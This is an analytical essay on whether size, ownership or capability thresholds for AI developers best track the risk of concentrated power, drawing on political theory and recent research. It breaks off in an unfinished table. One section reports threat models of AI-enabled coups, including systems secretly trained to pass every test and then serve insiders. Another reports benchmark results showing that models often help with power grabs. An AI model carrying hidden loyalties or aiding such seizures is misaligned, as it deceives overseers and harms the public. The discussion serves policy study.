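# Size, ownership and capability thresholds for AI developers: which best tracks the risk of concentrated power

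## What a threshold does and what kinds of concentrated power it might track

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence must decide whom their rules cover. A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, on clusters of chips that cost billions of dollars, while thousands of smaller firms, universities and hobbyists train modest models or adapt ones built by others. Few people want the smaller developers to file the same safety reports as the largest companies. AI rules therefore usually contain a *threshold* (or *trigger*), a test for determining who is subject to their obligations. Lawmakers can base that test on the size of the developer or its computing clusters, on who owns and controls the developer, or on what its models can do.

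Much of the debate about these tests has concerned accidents and misuse, such as a model helping somebody build a weapon. Another worry is that AI will give a few people or organisations too much power over everyone else. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in a Delphi study, a survey in which participants read each other's anonymous reasoning and may revise their answers. Those with relevant expertise put the chance of catastrophic harm from the centralisation of power between 2025 and 2030 at 18% on average (95% interval 12% to 25%) if governments and companies carry on as they are, and at 11% if they take practical, cost-effective precautions. Of the whole panel, 23.5% placed it among their three greatest concerns, a share exceeded only by weapons and cyberattacks.

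These figures record opinion, and the terms the experts were given were loosely defined. More than $100 billion in financial losses was enough for a harm to count as catastrophic, and the description the experts rated combined concentrated power with an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A country can become more unequal without anyone gaining the ability to overrule everybody else. To judge which threshold best tracks the risk, and whether size should count in its own right, we need to understand how thresholds go wrong and then define the power in question more precisely.

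### How a threshold works

A threshold determines which developers a rule applies to, but not what the rule requires of them. For example, a rule might require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and let auditors in. It helps to consider the threshold and the duties separately, because even a well-chosen threshold protects nobody if the duties are useless, and a complaint that a rule is too burdensome may have nothing to do with its threshold.

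The criterion is nearly always a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what lawmakers care about. Driving laws set a minimum age, for example, because a date of birth is easy to check and nobody can examine every teenager's judgement. Using a proxy is convenient, but it leads to two kinds of error. *Over-inclusion* means catching those who do not pose the risk, and *under-inclusion* means missing those who do.

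Take an invented industry of ten developers. Their annual revenues are $8 billion, $6 billion, $900 million, $700 million, $600 million, $200 million, $40 million, $15 million, $5 million and $1 million. Suppose that three of them really do pose a risk of concentrated power: the ones with $8 billion, $900 million and $15 million. The smallest of the three sells very little, but its founder alone controls an exceptionally capable model. A regulator who can see only revenue has these choices:

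| Revenue line | Developers caught | Caught but harmless (over-inclusion) | Dangerous but missed (under-inclusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $500 million | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| $10 million | 8 | 5 | 0 |

Lowering a revenue threshold means missing fewer dangerous companies but covering more harmless ones, and raising it has the opposite effect. Any revenue threshold low enough to cover the $15 million company also covers harmless firms that earn more. Only a criterion that tracks the danger more closely could reduce both errors at once, and most of the argument over thresholds is about whether such a criterion exists and whether anyone can measure it.

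The two errors are rarely equally serious. If the duty is a short annual filing, five needless filings may be acceptable for the sake of catching the founder. If the duty is to obtain a licence that takes a year to get, lawmakers have to worry far more about over-inclusion. So even for a given risk, the right threshold depends on what happens to those who cross it.

Lawmakers can also combine criteria. A rule that applies to developers with high revenue *and* very capable models covers fewer firms than either test would alone, which reduces over-inclusion but worsens under-inclusion. A rule that applies to developers with high revenue *or* very capable models does the reverse. A criterion is a *separate basis* if meeting it is enough by itself to trigger obligations. Size can be a sensible extra filter because it spares small firms from paperwork, but that does not by itself justify using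 size as a separate basis.

A proxy is only useful if it changes before the harm occurs, but a company's accounts appear after the year they describe. Firms also have a reason to keep a number down once duties depend on it, for example by dividing the business among several companies. The usual remedy is to add the revenue or spending of every *affiliate* (a company under common control with the developer) to the developer's own.

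### Four places to draw the line

*Organisational size* can be measured by a developer's revenue, research spending, market value, users or staff. A size threshold is the clearest example of *entity-based regulation*, in which features of the company, rather than of a particular model or use, trigger the rules.

*Cluster size* is the computing capacity of a linked group of AI chips. Regulators can express it in operations per second, number of chips or the electrical power the site draws.

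An *ownership threshold* depends on who holds shares, votes or appointment rights in a developer, and how many they hold. Ownership is closely related to *control*, the practical ability to direct an organisation or its AI systems, but a person may have control without owning anything. A founder with a tenth of the shares and most of the votes has control, and an engineer who holds the only administrator password may have it too.

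A *capability threshold* is based on what a model can do. Evaluators can test the model directly, or a regulator can estimate its abilities from a proxy, most often *training compute*, the total number of calculations used to train it.

Cluster size and training compute are easy to confuse because both are measured in units built on the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind that computers perform on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations performed, in FLOP, while cluster size is the rate at which the hardware can perform them, in FLOP per second (*FLOP/s*), much as distance differs from speed. For example, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s, has a peak rate of 10^20 FLOP/s. Training seldom reaches the peak. At 40% of it, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations each second, so a 90-day training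 run (about 7.8 million seconds) uses roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

A cluster with a tenth of the chips could train the same model, but would need 900 days, or about two and a half years. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP in training compute would cover the finished model in both cases. A threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s in cluster size would cover only the owner of the larger cluster, and would still cover that owner after training ended, when the chips might be running many copies of a model someone else made. Unlike training compute, which is a property of a model, cluster size is a property of equipment that its owner can use for many purposes.

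### What counts as power

Revenue and chips are resources, and whether they amount to power depends on what power means. Most recent writing on AI starts from the sociologist Max Weber, who understood power as the chance that one party in a social relationship can carry out its will despite resistance. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs (2026) adapt this to an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. *Concentrated power* is then the ability of one actor or a small group to secure those outcomes against the resistance of many.

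Monopolies and authoritarian governments already concentrate power. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions to distinguish the extreme cases that AI might produce. AI must enable a single actor or small group to *acquire* economic, political or military power, or power over what people believe. That actor or group must use the power to severely *disempower* a majority of people. The disempowerment must also become *entrenched*, so that it reinforces itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

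They list several ways of meeting each condition. Acquisition can come from uneven access to the best models or to chips and data centres, or from circumstances that let one actor benefit more than others from AI that everybody can use. Disempowerment might happen through a coup, mass surveillance or a company's capture of regulators. Entrenchment can follow when a ruler no longer needs generals or workers no longer have labour to withdraw, because either change removes a check that used to make power temporary.

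Thresholds have to apply at the acquisition stage. A rule triggered only by entrenchment would by definition come too late, and one triggered only by mass disempowerment would depend on the people who had just lost power to enforce it. But at the acquisition stage, most of those who meet the condition have harmed nobody and may never do so. Any rule against concentrated power that acts in time will therefore cover some who would never have caused harm.

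Weber's definition best fits *personal* power, in which an identifiable person imposes their will. The head of a company with a very popular AI assistant would exercise this kind of power by telling staff to make the assistant disparage a politician who wants to regulate the company. *Impersonal* power works through rules, systems or dependence, without anyone willing the particular result. For example, a hospital might build its records, triage and billing around one supplier's model. If the supplier then retires that model for all its customers at once, the hospital must rework its procedures on the supplier's timetable, even though nobody at the supplier considered the hospital.

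Philosophers disagree about whether dependence of that sort is power. Someone who counts only deliberate acts will look for suspicious people, while someone who counts dependence will look for large systems. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) design a composite measure of who holds power over AI. They borrow a distinction between *episodic* power, which an agent exercises; *dispositional* power, a capacity an agent has even if it goes unused; and *systemic* power, the unequal distribution of such capacities by social arrangements. They limit their index to episodic power held by one party over another, which makes measurement more manageable but largely excludes dependence like the hospital's.

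The same paper repeats an old warning from political science that people who try to measure power tend to reduce it to one number, or to resources such as money. A threshold in dollars or FLOP does both. But a threshold only has to sort developers into those with duties and those without, which is easier than measuring how powerful each one is. A crude number can sort them well if it correlates with the danger. Whether it does depends on how the power would arise, which could happen in at least four different ways.

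The *markers* of each kind of concentrated power are the things an outside observer, such as a regulator, auditor or journalist, could measure beforehand. A good threshold catches developers when these markers are moving in the wrong direction, and early enough for somebody to act.

### A small group seizes power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), the fullest account of this route, starts from the premise that seizing a country has always taken many people. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to process orders, technicians have to keep infrastructure running, and any of them can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. AI systems able to do this work would reduce the need for human cooperation, and with it people's opportunities to refuse.

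Davidson and his co-authors describe three dynamics. With *singular loyalties*, a head of government or a military commander replaces human staff, who owed allegiance to a constitution or an office, with AI systems that obey only that leader. With *secret loyalties*, insiders at a developer train a system to secretly serve them. The system behaves well in every test, the army or civil service adopts it, and it acts for the insiders once enough depends on it. With *exclusive access*, only a few people in a company or a government can use the most capable systems. They use superior weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking to build up an advantage until nobody can stop them.

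All three depend on AI far more capable than a system that could run an office unaided, and the argument weakens if several rival groups reach that level at about the same time. A general with a loyal AI staff has less of an advantage when the parliament, the courts and the other services have equally able systems. That is the reason for the emphasis on access. Stead and Hobbs distinguish a lead that one laboratory builds gradually from a sudden one, which might follow if AI systems began to improve AI systems rapidly inside a single company. A sudden lead leaves outsiders little time to notice it.

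One observable sign of concentrated power is the gap between the best system a developer uses internally and the best that anyone outside can use, measured in months or test scores. Others are how many people have unrestricted access to the internal system, whether any one person can change its instructions without a second person's approval, and how many independent suppliers provide the AI that the armed forces and ministries rely on. A regulator with powers of inspection could establish all of these, but a journalist could not establish most of them.

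Researchers can already measure how publicly available models respond when somebody asks for help in gaining power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models from American and Chinese developers on 576 requests written for the study. The models refused 3.1% of requests for self-empowerment, in which the user gains power and nobody loses it; 14.5% of requests for disempowerment, in which another party loses power and the user gains none; and 23.6% of requests for power grabbing, in which the user takes power from someone else. All 24 models refused self-empowerment least often and power grabbing most often. They also refused more often when the target was larger, rejecting 13.8% of power grabs against an individual and 41.3% of those against a whole society.

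Even so, most requests to take power from a whole society received at least some substantive help. Refusal rates for power-shifting requests ranged from about 1% to about 35% across models. Whether the user was a newcomer or already dominant made little difference. The researchers found no detectable effect within any one type of request, and only a modest rise in refusals for more powerful users when they pooled the three types. Ideally, a test meant to guard against concentration would show that models are much more reluctant to help users who are already dominant.

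Refusal rates are the easiest marker of a coming seizure of power to collect, but they reveal least about the people with the most opportunity to attempt one. Martorell and colleagues tested models that any customer can reach, using single messages that specified no means, with extended reasoning switched off. Davidson and his co-authors worry about people inside developers and governments, who may be able to use versions without the safeguards. Tests like Martorell's would also miss a secret loyalty that had been competently built into a model.

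None of these markers measures size. Large developers may be more likely to have the best internal models, since training them costs so much, but the danger comes from exclusive access. A company of fifty people with a secret lead would qualify, while a giant company might not if it sells its best model to everyone.

### A firm turns market dominance into political influence

Here nobody needs to break the law, and elections may continue as before. A firm gains a commanding position in some part of the AI business, and customers build their work around its products, which makes leaving expensive. The firm spends its profits on lobbying, donations and publicity, and governments that rely on its services hesitate to oppose it. The resulting policies protect its position, and its profits grow again. Kulveit and colleagues describe this loop between economic and political power and offer as a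 precedent the tobacco industry, which spent money for decades to shape both state policy and public attitudes to smoking.

AI might make the loop tighter than it was for tobacco. Governments could refuse to buy cigarettes, but *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) traces how control over computing, cloud services, data, models and distribution can create dependencies that public institutions, workers, researchers and smaller firms find hard to escape. An interview with Hadshar by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, includes an extreme scenario in which voters grow rich and elect whoever promises them the most comfort, while a handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment and shape what everybody reads.

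The route has two links, dominance and its conversion into influence, and observers are much better at measuring dominance. They usually use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. Four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 100² = 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, reports that economists warn against inferring market power directly from concentration, because an efficient firm can win a large share of a market that remains fiercely competitive. It also notes that the index depends heavily on how the analyst defines the market.

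A concentration index for "the AI industry" means little unless one knows where it draws the industry's borders and what it counts. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) tracked business ties among companies from December 2022 to June 2026 and found them becoming more concentrated even as the number of companies rose. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) measured downloads of open models, which their makers publish for anyone to run, and found concentration falling steeply, with the share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty rising from 20% to more than half. The two findings can both be right because they measure different things, neither of which is sales revenue.

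The difficulty of switching providers is probably a better sign of dominance. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes the problems as worst where people cannot understand a decision, negotiate their conditions, change providers or obtain a review, and it does not treat the existence of a rival product as enough. An observer could record how much it costs a large customer to switch suppliers and how many months it takes, or count the ministries that have no second supplier ready.

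Evidence of the conversion into influence includes lobbying and donation records, where the law requires them, and counts of officials who move between a firm and its regulator. These show a firm's efforts to gain influence more clearly than the results. A firm that the government depends on may spend very little on lobbying because it doesn't need to.

Measures of size, such as revenue, users and market value, track this kind of power better than they track the risk of a coup, because a firm gains influence through its money and the customers who depend on it. But a large company whose customers have many alternatives has much less leverage than a smaller one that supplies something nobody can do without.

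### People lose influence as institutions stop needing them

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose power without anybody seizing it. On their account, economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, but mostly because institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can neglect the population for long. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed close to 60% of it for over a century.

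If AI became a cheaper and better substitute for most human work, firms that kept people in charge of decisions would lose ground to firms that did not, and countries that held back would fear falling behind their rivals. Workers would earn less and spend less, so production would shift towards those who had money. Taxes would come increasingly from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a *rentier state*, which lives on oil revenue or similar income and can ignore its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes.

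The obvious remedies can make matters worse. For example, if the government supports everyone out of AI revenue, people keep their income but come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. This route is also the clearest case of impersonal power among the four, because nobody has to plan it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of gradual loss of control as unintentional, caused by many agents, and lacking a single defining event.

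The loss of human influence as AI replaces human labour may not count as concentrated power. Kulveit and colleagues allow that AI may enrich a small group of humans, but stress another possibility, in which influence passes to AI systems and no human group holds it. Stead and Hobbs, who define concentrated power as held by an actor or small group, list the redundancy of human labour among the mechanisms that entrench it. Under their definition, redundancy removes people's means of resisting someone else's power but does not itself amount to concentrated power. There is good reason to consider it when setting thresholds either way, since a population with no bargaining power is easy for whoever next seeks power to dominate.

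The argument also has weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. But mass unemployment tends to bring political upheaval, and a collapse in consumer spending would hurt the companies that pay for new models. Either could stall the process partway. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that delegating work to machines does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it.

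Kulveit and colleagues propose markers for all this, but admit that observers have no outside reference point to compare them with. In the economy, they would track labour's share of national income, AI's share counted separately, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. In culture, the measure might be how much widely consumed content humans still create. In politics, they suggest tracking the role of AI in courts, policy and the security forces, and using the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still follow it. The share of tax revenue that comes from wages would be a natural addition, given how much the argument relies on the rentier comparison.

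Some markers that seem useful are misleading. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as automation advances, then collapse before it is complete. Someone tracking wages would therefore feel reassured for most of the process.

These markers describe countries rather than developers, which is a deeper problem for threshold design. Fifty medium-sized developers supplying a million firms could bring about the same loss of influence as one giant. A threshold can still identify the companies whose products cause most of the displacement and require them to report how customers use those products, but no threshold can detect the displacement itself.

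### A state takes over or directs a developer

The last route starts when a government wants the most capable AI and a private company controls it. The government can buy the company, pass a law to requisition it, or make contracts and permits conditional on obedience. Milder pressure may also be enough. Stead and Hobbs list seizing control "using policy, force or coercion" as one way access to AI could instantly become lopsided, and they call the dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot".

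This route is dangerous because it combines AI with powers that only states have. A company cannot arrest anyone, however good its surveillance system is. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a government might use AI to watch the population closely, predict unrest and stop protests before they begin, while the automated parts of its security forces no longer use the discretion a human officer would have when given an intolerable order. Competition between states pushes even governments without these aims towards adopting such systems.

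State direction is not inherently sinister. Governments routinely direct arms manufacturers and nuclear operators, and one may reasonably prefer that an elected government, rather than an unelected founder, control a dangerous technology. Public control can reduce the concentration of power when courts, legislatures and a free press limit what the executive does with it. Without those limits, it combines the country's two largest concentrations of power, the state's and the developer's. The effect of state direction therefore depends mainly on how strong the limits are, which we can't learn by measuring the developer.

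Some markers are on the public record, including a government's shares and board seats, any special share that gives it a veto, and the statutes under which ministers could issue orders to a company. The fraction of a developer's revenue that comes from the state shows how much a threat to cancel contracts would hurt. It would also help to know whether a government agency holds its own copy of a model, which it could run without the developer's consent, and whether the state relies on one supplier or several, but both facts will often be secret.

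These are mostly signs of dispositional power, the capacity that an actor has but may never use. A statute that allows a takeover of a developer can go unused for decades and then be invoked suddenly. Invoking it would change who can give the developer orders without immediately changing its revenue, its chips or the abilities of its models.

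## The argument that scale itself produces concentrated and impersonal power

In the four routes to concentrated power described above, size matters mostly because it comes with other things, such as exclusive access, money or customers who cannot leave. An older tradition in social thought treats scale itself as a cause of power. On this view, the hospital that must rework its procedures when a supplier retires a model is in that position because of the system's scale, not because the supplier is unusually careless. The people running a system that large could not consider every customer, and the hospital would face the same problem with any other system of that size.

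If that is right, size is more than a convenient proxy, and lawmakers have a reason to make it a separate basis for obligations. The argument has three premises:

1. Beyond some size, an organisation or technical system can run only through hierarchy and central coordination.
2. That coordination gives those at the centre power over others, and makes the power impersonal.
3. This happens whoever owns the system.

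The conclusion is that size alone should trigger obligations. No single writer makes the whole argument, and some who supply its premises would reject the conclusion. These writers also have an important disagreement about what has to be large.

### More of the same, or something new

In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, the legal scholars McKenna and Hartzog (2026) complain that lawmakers usually take scale to mean only "more". Scale is *more* when the same kind of effect grows with the amount of an activity, and *different* when new kinds of effect appear. For example, one doorbell camera with facial recognition can identify whoever comes to one door, but enough of them on enough streets may leave few public places where anyone can remain anonymous.

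They describe four ways scale can change a problem. It can change who is affected, as when data about some people lets a company draw conclusions about others who never supplied any. It can create new problems, as with delivery robots, which are an annoyance in small numbers but make a pavement unusable when there are thousands. It can overturn earlier assumptions about costs and benefits, because collecting public information by hand seems harmless until software collects all of it. And it can make familiar remedies ineffective, since suing over individual falsehoods is futile when machines produce them faster than courts can hear cases.

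Size is a plausible separate basis for regulation only if large developers have a kind of power that small ones lack. If a large developer merely causes more of a familiar harm, lawmakers can regulate that harm and use size only to decide which developers the rules cover.

However, McKenna and Hartzog's definition concerns the amount of an activity, which need not match the size of any organisation. Passers-by would lose their anonymity whether the doorbell cameras came from one company or fifty, but a threshold based on developer size would catch the problem only if they came from one.

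### Does size require a centre?

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, gave the classic argument for the first premise in *On Authority* (1872), a reply to anarchists who wanted to abolish authority altogether. He defines authority as the imposition of another's will on ours. His examples include a cotton mill, where the cotton passes through at least six operations and steam drives the machines. Everyone has to start and stop at the same hours, and constant questions about production and materials have to be settled somehow. Engels finds the same need on the railways, and most of all on a ship in danger, where everybody's life depends on instant obedience to one person. He concludes that anyone who wants to abolish authority in large-scale industry wants to abolish industry itself.

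Engels allows the mill workers to settle their questions by majority vote, but he counts that as authority too, because each individual still has to give way. His anarchist opponents answered that delegates merely carry out a commission the members have entrusted to them, and he accused them of thinking that renaming a thing changes it. For our purposes the anarchists had a point, because a vote of all the workers on the mill's hours binds everyone without putting anyone in charge. Engels shows that large systems need common decisions, but not that a few people have to make them.

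The German sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that a few people usually come to control a large organisation. He wrote that whoever says organisation says oligarchy, a claim now known as the "iron law of oligarchy". His main case was the German Social Democratic Party, the first socialist party with a million members, to which he had belonged for several years. Part of his explanation is physical. He argued that regular meetings of a thousand members face severe problems of room and distance, and that meetings of ten thousand are impossible and no speaker could be heard at one. Members therefore leave decisions to representatives, who become full-time professionals with interests of their own.

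Online voting means members no longer have to meet in one hall, but a small group still has to draft the question, since ten thousand people cannot all write a proposal. Even Jacobin's critical *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) grants that professional functionaries tend to dominate large parties. The best-known exception is the American printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956), where two organised parties competed for office and members voted incumbents out. This one exception is enough to refute Michels's iron law of oligarchy, but Lipset and his colleagues thought it depended on unusual conditions, so it does little to weaken the claim that large organisations tend towards oligarchy.

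Max Weber, whose definition of power most writers on AI adopt, explained hierarchy differently. In "Bureaucracy", a chapter of *Economy and Society*, he compares bureaucracy to machine production because it is faster and more precise than the alternatives, and often cheaper for complicated tasks. But he says that administrative tasks encourage bureaucracy more by becoming broader and harder than by growing in quantity. Rome and England ran great empires with rather little administration because the state took on few tasks. Ancient Egypt developed a bureaucracy of scribes because it had to regulate the whole country's water supply.

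If Weber is right, complexity causes much of the hierarchy that the first premise attributes to scale. A developer that sells one standard model to a hundred million people may need less hierarchy than a hospital with two thousand staff, which has to coordinate surgery, pharmacy, cleaning and night shifts.

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner separates technologies that *require* a particular arrangement of power from those that are *strongly compatible* with one. He argues that the atom bomb requires a rigid chain of command under any kind of government, because an unpredictable bomb is intolerable. Solar panels, according to their advocates, are compatible with local democratic control but don't require it.

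Most large systems are harder to classify. Winner cites the business historian Alfred Chandler, who documented how American railways came to depend on hierarchies of salaried managers because track, locomotives and timetables over long distances needed more supervision than a traditional family firm could provide. Winner accepts that many large systems are highly compatible with this sort of management, but leaves open whether they require it. When he wrote, the usual counterexamples to the claim that they do were Swedish car-assembly teams and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia. He also observes that people tend to treat smooth operation as the only consideration, and so dismiss proposals to give workers a say.

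Some large systems are *polycentric*, meaning that they have many centres of decision, none of which controls all the others. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation water, and described lasting arrangements of what she called *nested enterprises*. In eastern Spain, farmers have shared water this way for close to a thousand years. Local associations allocate the water within each canal and monitor their own members, while a tribunal in Valencia, which has met every Thursday for at least five centuries, resolves disputes between communities. The economist E. F. Schumacher, who worked for Britain's nationalised coal industry, similarly proposed in *Small Is Beautiful* (1973) that a very large organisation could divide itself into semi-independent units and so achieve smallness within bigness.

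Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* applies Ostrom's work to AI. The institute, which funds AI builders, rejects proposals to replace the large developers with federations of community-owned models, because somebody would still have to pay for the computing, set common standards and settle disputes between communities. It prefers bodies that govern how people use AI. For example, a medical licensing board could refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe tools, and an insurer could charge those practices more.

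The example of the Spanish farmers may apply only partly to AI. Ostrom found that many shared arrangements failed, and that in those that lasted, users governed the resource. Customers of an AI developer do not govern its data centres. Cosmos Institute concedes that no number of nested bodies will disperse the production of the most capable models. Another of its essays, *Autonomy or Empire*, contrasts training those models, which takes clusters costing billions, with adapting a finished open model, which a university or a committed hobbyist can afford. The first premise is therefore plausible for frontier training but much weaker for what people do with models afterwards.

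### Power without a person behind it

Engels describes authority over people inside the mill. People worried about concentrated power in society care mainly about everyone outside it, so the second premise needs an account of how central coordination gives power over outsiders.

Weber suggests that as administration grows, the equipment needed for it gathers in a few hands. Soldiers who once brought their own weapons come to rely on an army that issues them, and scientists who need costly equipment come to rely on the head of the institute that owns it. Outsiders also come to depend on the administration, because they lack the training and specialisation to replace it and chaos results if it stops. Even a parliament that is formally in charge is an amateur compared with its own officials, who protect that advantage with secrecy.

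An AI developer fits much of this description. Researchers without a large computing cluster depend on those who have one, customers cannot take over the service if it fails, and legislators know less about the models than the people who build them do.

The power is impersonal because officials follow general rules. Weber writes that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it eliminates love and hatred from official business. The American historian Lewis Mumford thought this impersonality had gone further. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), he divided technology into a "democratic" kind, small in scale and directed by the craftsman or farmer using it, and an "authoritarian" kind, centred on large systems. He argued that in modern authoritarian technology, authority lies in the system itself rather than with a visible king, and even the managers are trapped. In his view,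 people accept this because the system supplies food, transport and entertainment in quantities once available to very few, on condition that they want only what it provides.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody". She meant that people are still ruled but cannot find anyone to answer for the rules, which she regarded as a form of tyranny. McKenna and Hartzog give a small modern example. Online platforms receive so many copyright complaints that handling each one individually would be enormously expensive, so they have built automated systems, which also block some legitimate uses. When a musician's lawful clip is removed this way, there may be no person who made the decision.

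Power of this sort can also reorganise an industry without anyone planning it. Winner describes a mechanical tomato harvester, developed at the University of California, that cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. Mechanisation eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the end of the 1970s. Winner knew of nobody who claimed that the inventors had plotted this, and he blamed a long pattern of public research favouring large agricultural businesses.

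In *Energy and Equity*, the social critic Ivan Illich (1974) uses the term *radical monopoly* for a situation in which people cannot do without a product, whoever sells it. For example, cities spread out to suit the car until nobody can walk to work. A government can break up an ordinary monopoly, in which customers have only one seller, but making a city walkable again is harder. A thousand small carmakers could have produced the same sprawl as one giant, so firm size is a poor guide to this kind of power.

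A more basic objection is that people often have good reason to prefer impersonal power. Weber points out that democratic movements demanded equality before the law and guarantees against arbitrary treatment because they wanted to stop depending on the personal favour of lords. Someone applying for a loan may well want a fixed rule that ignores her surname, even if the rule sometimes produces a foolish result. An office with ranks also lets her appeal to a higher official. Weber adds that rules do not serve everyone equally, since formal equality does little for people without property, who want officials to even out their chances in life.

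Philip Pettit, a leading philosopher in the republican tradition of thought about freedom, would locate the problem in uncontrolled power rather than in scale. On his account, one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices at will, without the other having any control over the interference. A slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could change his mind. Similarly, a village landlord who can evict whomever he likes dominates his tenants, while an enormous electricity company may dominate nobody if regulators and courts control what it can do to its customers. Cosmos Institute also writes, "Freedom has never depended on power being small." It draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of early American democracy, who saw that pressure to conform could make a small, decentralised community unfree.

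Defenders of a size criterion can reply that the institutions that check a company must grow as it does. A regulator with fifty staff may control a company of five hundred well but be unable to control one whose legal department is larger than the agency. Louis Brandeis, later a US Supreme Court justice, told a Senate committee in 1911 that a corporation might be too large for a free people to tolerate even if it was still efficient. The legal scholar Tim Wu revived this argument in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), warning that concentrated private wealth buys political power.

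That reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it concedes an important point to Pettit. If size is dangerous because it makes power harder to check, then size is again a proxy, this time for unchecked power. A size threshold would unnecessarily cover large companies that are effectively supervised and miss small ones that no one supervises.

### Whether ownership matters

Engels tested the third premise by imagining that a revolution had already happened and the workers owned the mill. He concluded that the machines would still require everyone to be at their posts at the same hours. Weber writes that a bureaucracy has the same character whether its authority is called private or public. Illich held that a society's dependence on high energy use degrades social relations as much under socialism as under capitalism. The Austrian economist Leopold Kohr extended the idea to countries in *The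 Breakdown of Nations* (1957), arguing that a state becomes aggressive once its power passes a critical size, whatever its ideology.

*Autonomy or Empire* draws a rough comparison between the nineteenth-century railways of Russia and the United States. In Russia, lines radiated from St Petersburg and Moscow so that the government could move troops and bind the provinces to the capital. In the United States, private investors built lines westward with public subsidies and land grants, and their corporations fixed freight rates and lobbied legislatures. Both systems concentrated power, as the third premise predicts, but Russian peasants had to fear the army, while American farmers had to fear high freight charges. Ownership affected who held the power and what they used it for, and therefore which remedies were available.

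Several Marxist writers go further and deny that scale is the source of the compulsion. Marx seems to have disagreed with Engels about this. Winner notes that in *Capital* Marx expects modern machinery to make the old factory division of labour unnecessary, and blames its survival on the capitalist form of industry. In *Mute Compulsion* (2023), the philosopher Søren Mau develops Marx's remark that economic relations compel people silently. Workers who own no land or machinery must sell their labour, and firms must match their competitors' costs or close, without anyone having to order them to. This pressure is as strong on a family bakery as on a multinational, and perhaps stronger.

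In *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), Moishe Postone also argued that capitalism dominates people through impersonal pressures, above all the pressure to produce at the socially normal pace. But he did not think state ownership ended this, because wage labour and the drive to produce can continue after the state takes over the factories. He would therefore agree that changing the owner is not enough, though he would disagree that size is the reason.

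There is also evidence that owners sometimes present a choice as a technical necessity. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines at his Chicago factory at an estimated cost of $500,000. Winner reports that they made worse castings at a higher cost than before. McCormick wanted them because unskilled workers could operate them, which let him get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, when the union was gone. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, suspects something similar about AI. Cosmos Institute quotes its view that the "bigger-is-better" approach to building models fits the incentives of the largest technology companies well.

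The disagreement matters for thresholds because, if impersonal compulsion comes from competition, splitting one giant developer into five would make every company smaller but leave the compulsion in place. It might even strengthen it, since each of the five would have to release its models before the other four did. But competition cannot explain everything that people find impersonal about large organisations. A tax office has no competitors and makes no profit, yet people still find it impersonal to deal with. Competition and administration are probably two separate sources of impersonal power, and size is some guide to the administrative kind but a very poor measure of competitive pressure.

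### From a true claim to a usable number

Even if the three premises hold, a lawmaker still has to decide where to set the threshold, and a true claim about size in general may not yield a specific number.

Illich came closest to providing a threshold. He argued that beyond a certain point additional energy gives negative returns, and that the faster the fastest travellers go, the less equal and free the typical traveller becomes. He therefore proposed a speed limit of 15 miles per hour for vehicles, so that cars could not displace bicycles. Speed is easy to measure and closely connected to the harm, because fast vehicles allow homes and workplaces to move so far apart. Few size thresholds have both advantages. Illich's limit applies to the vehicle, regardless of the manufacturer's size.

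In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Illich proposed that tools and institutions pass two watersheds. After the first, their benefits are clear, and after the second, they begin to defeat their own purpose and serve the professionals who run them. Even he found the general case difficult and called one chapter "The Elusive Threshold", but he placed medicine's watersheds around 1913 and in the mid-1950s. He identified these dates in hindsight, and they would not have helped a health minister in 1940 judge how many hospitals or doctors were too many.

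The writers also have different quantities in mind, and each would lead a regulator to measure something else about an AI developer:

| Writer | What grows | Nearest measure for an AI developer |
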